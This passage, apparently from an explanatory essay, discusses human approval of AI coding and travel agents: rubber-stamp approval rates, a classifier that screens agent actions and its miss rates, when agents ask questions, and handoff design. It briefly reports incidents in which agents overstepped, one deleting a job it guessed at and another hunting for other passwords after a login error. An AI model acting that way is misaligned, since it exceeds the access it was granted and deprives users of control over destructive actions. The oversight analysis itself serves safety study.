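The rule also assumes that the person who answers will catch the mistake. The best evidence on this comes from coding agents, which often need permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

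That figure alone doesn't show that people are careless, since 97% of the requests may have been harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it missed.

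Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through many requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful when a mistake could harm their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the agent, used the result to justify asking its customers less often. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

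This changes the calculation for the ticket. If *q* is the probability that the person catches a mistake, asking is worthwhile only if:

**q × p × C > I**

With a *q* of 13.6%, asking about the $600 ticket saves an average of 0.136 × $30, or about $4.08, which is less than the $5 it costs. Asking would be worthwhile only if the person gave the question more attention than the testers gave theirs.

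*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of code review, found that people approved more of the code written by AI agents as they gained experience reviewing it. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The rise depended on each reviewer's experience, not on the date, and the size of the proposed changes hardly varied. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have learned, correctly, which agents to trust, or given the agents clearer tasks. But they also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, which would be worrying if the code was no better.

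The problem is older than AI agents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often paused because of software faults, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* recounts that they also pressed it when the machine was delivering massive overdoses. Six patients received them, and three died. In effect, the machine handed an exception to a person who had no way to tell a harmless pause from a lethal one.

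Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had added rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A classification like Waghmare and Sufi's would not solve this, because it would have required about as many approvals as a simple rule about reading and writing.

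People seem to review a whole plan more closely than a single request. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Users probably made some of those rejections because they had changed their minds, not because they had found errors. Still, a traveller can judge a plan such as "fly on Friday, return on Monday, hotel near the conference" much more easily than a line of code, and only has to do so once.

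### Letting software screen the requests

Anthropic responded by using the classifier for routine approvals and bringing in a person only occasionally. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage checks them again.

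In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

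When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. The user therefore gets one question about a persistent problem instead of dozens about routine commands. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends instead. Anthropic says this does not replace careful human review of high-stakes actions, such as changes to important infrastructure.

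### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Permission requests follow fixed rules, but agents can also stop to ask a question of their own. Cosmic, a software company, reports that in Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. According to the summary of the study in Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%.

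The agent also asked questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. This doesn't show that it asked at the right moments, because it can ask many questions during a difficult task and still go wrong at a point where it didn't ask. People's reasons for interrupting the agent suggest that this happens. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context, which the agent could presumably have asked for in some cases.

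Anthropic's internal incident log contains clearer failures. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a shared system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other passwords instead of asking for permission. Both agents tried to resolve a gap in their instructions or permissions by themselves. The log does not show how often such errors happen.

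People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that some of them may simply have changed a default setting they disliked.

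Watching an agent for trouble works only if the person can step in before the damage is done. It suits editing code in a project folder, which the user can restore, but not buying a non-refundable ticket. Complex tasks also get less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls in simple tasks but only 67% in complex ones.

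### What a handoff should contain

Gray's message "Help, I can't handle this" would leave the travel clerk with nearly all the work. A usable handoff lets the clerk decide without having to reconstruct the case. Suppose the agent has booked the hotel and the flight, this time with cancellable fares, but can't confirm a car:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Completed actions | Hotel booked for $450 and flight for $600, with both booking references |
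| Open problems | The first car company has no cars. A request to a second one timed out, and it may have gone through |
| What the agency can still undo | The hotel until 18:00 today, for $100; the flight until midnight, for $120 |
| Decision needed | Should the customer go without a car and take a taxi for $90, or should the agency cancel the trip for $220? |
| If nobody answers | At 17:30 the question goes to the duty manager. At 17:55 the agent keeps both bookings |

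The list of completed actions should come from the software's log or, better, from the airline and the hotel. If the agent wrongly treats a booking as cancelled, it will repeat the mistake in its summary. Actions with an unknown outcome need a separate entry, because the clerk may have to resolve them first. For example, if the second car company accepted the booking, the clerk has nothing left to decide.

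Background information also helps the person resolve the exception. At the company Strong and Miller studied, experts processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, who spent longer searching for solutions. For example, salespeople often asked for priority treatment, but only the experts knew which customers were important. An agent can attach such information to its question, along with the alternatives it has already tried, so that the clerk doesn't spend what might be ten minutes phoning the car company that has just refused.

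The options for undoing work should include prices and times, since these can change before the clerk answers. The clerk should also be able to make the decision. Answering "Allow this command?" requires reading code, while choosing between a taxi and a cancellation requires knowing what the customer wants. If the clerk doesn't know that, the question should go to the customer.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe a rule that sends a case to a superior if the head of department doesn't react within two weeks. For the trip, the request and any escalation have to finish before 18:00, when the hotel booking becomes irreversible, so waiting past then means keeping the bookings. If the customer would have preferred to cancel, keeping them costs an extra $350, because the hotel keeps $450 instead of $100. If the customer would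 have been happy with a taxi, cancelling costs $220 and they also miss the trip. Keeping the bookings is the better default if most customers would still travel. But the agent should never treat silence as permission for a new irreversible action, such as buying another ticket.

When the answer arrives, the agent should check the bookings again before acting on it, because the clerk may have phoned the hotel or the fare may have changed in the meantime. Mourão and Antunes let people record such outside actions in the exception's history, but a busy clerk may forget.

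### People who are out of practice

Even a complete handoff may reach someone who no longer knows how to solve the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge made this objection to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the rest. Bainbridge, as quoted by Strong and Miller, called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks". It includes the hardest tasks, and the people doing them no longer get practice on the easy ones.

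Strong and Miller saw the same problem at the electronics company. Software processed the simple orders, so staff received the complex ones without first gaining experience on simpler cases. Under the insurance company's storm plan, by contrast, temporary staff started with simple claims. If an agent handled all the simple claims, newcomers would have nothing easy to learn on, and after some years the company might run out of experienced staff for the complex ones.

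People also pay less attention when they rely on automation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn of a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of these problems, compared with 3% for people without it. A clerk who still has the skill to fix a wrong booking could fail to notice it because the agent is usually right.

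One reply is that people should set the rules, choose which systems to protect and review whole plans, while software checks the individual actions. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue and gives people work that they seem to do with more care. It answers only part of Bainbridge's objection, though, because someone who writes travel policy all year gets no practice in rebooking stranded customers.

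Strong and Miller suggest using the software for training as a partial solution. An agent could take a new clerk through past exceptions and compare the clerk's answers with what experienced colleagues did. This would be cheap, but clerks wouldn't feel pressure in practice cases, and the agent's records may omit what the experts knew but didn't write down.

Better agents may well solve many of the hard cases too. The remaining cases would then be rarer and harder still, and people would have even less practice handling them.

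A more direct remedy is to keep giving people some ordinary work. Suppose an agency books 1,000 trips a month and sends a random 5% of them to its clerks. If each trip takes 20 minutes and a clerk costs $50 an hour, this adds about $830 a month. The agency could get more for the same money if the agent also prepared a booking for each of these trips, without making it, and the clerk compared the two afterwards. The differences would reveal mistakes that the agent doesn't notice, such as a car booked for the wrong week. They would also give the agency a measured value of *p* for deciding when the agent has to ask.
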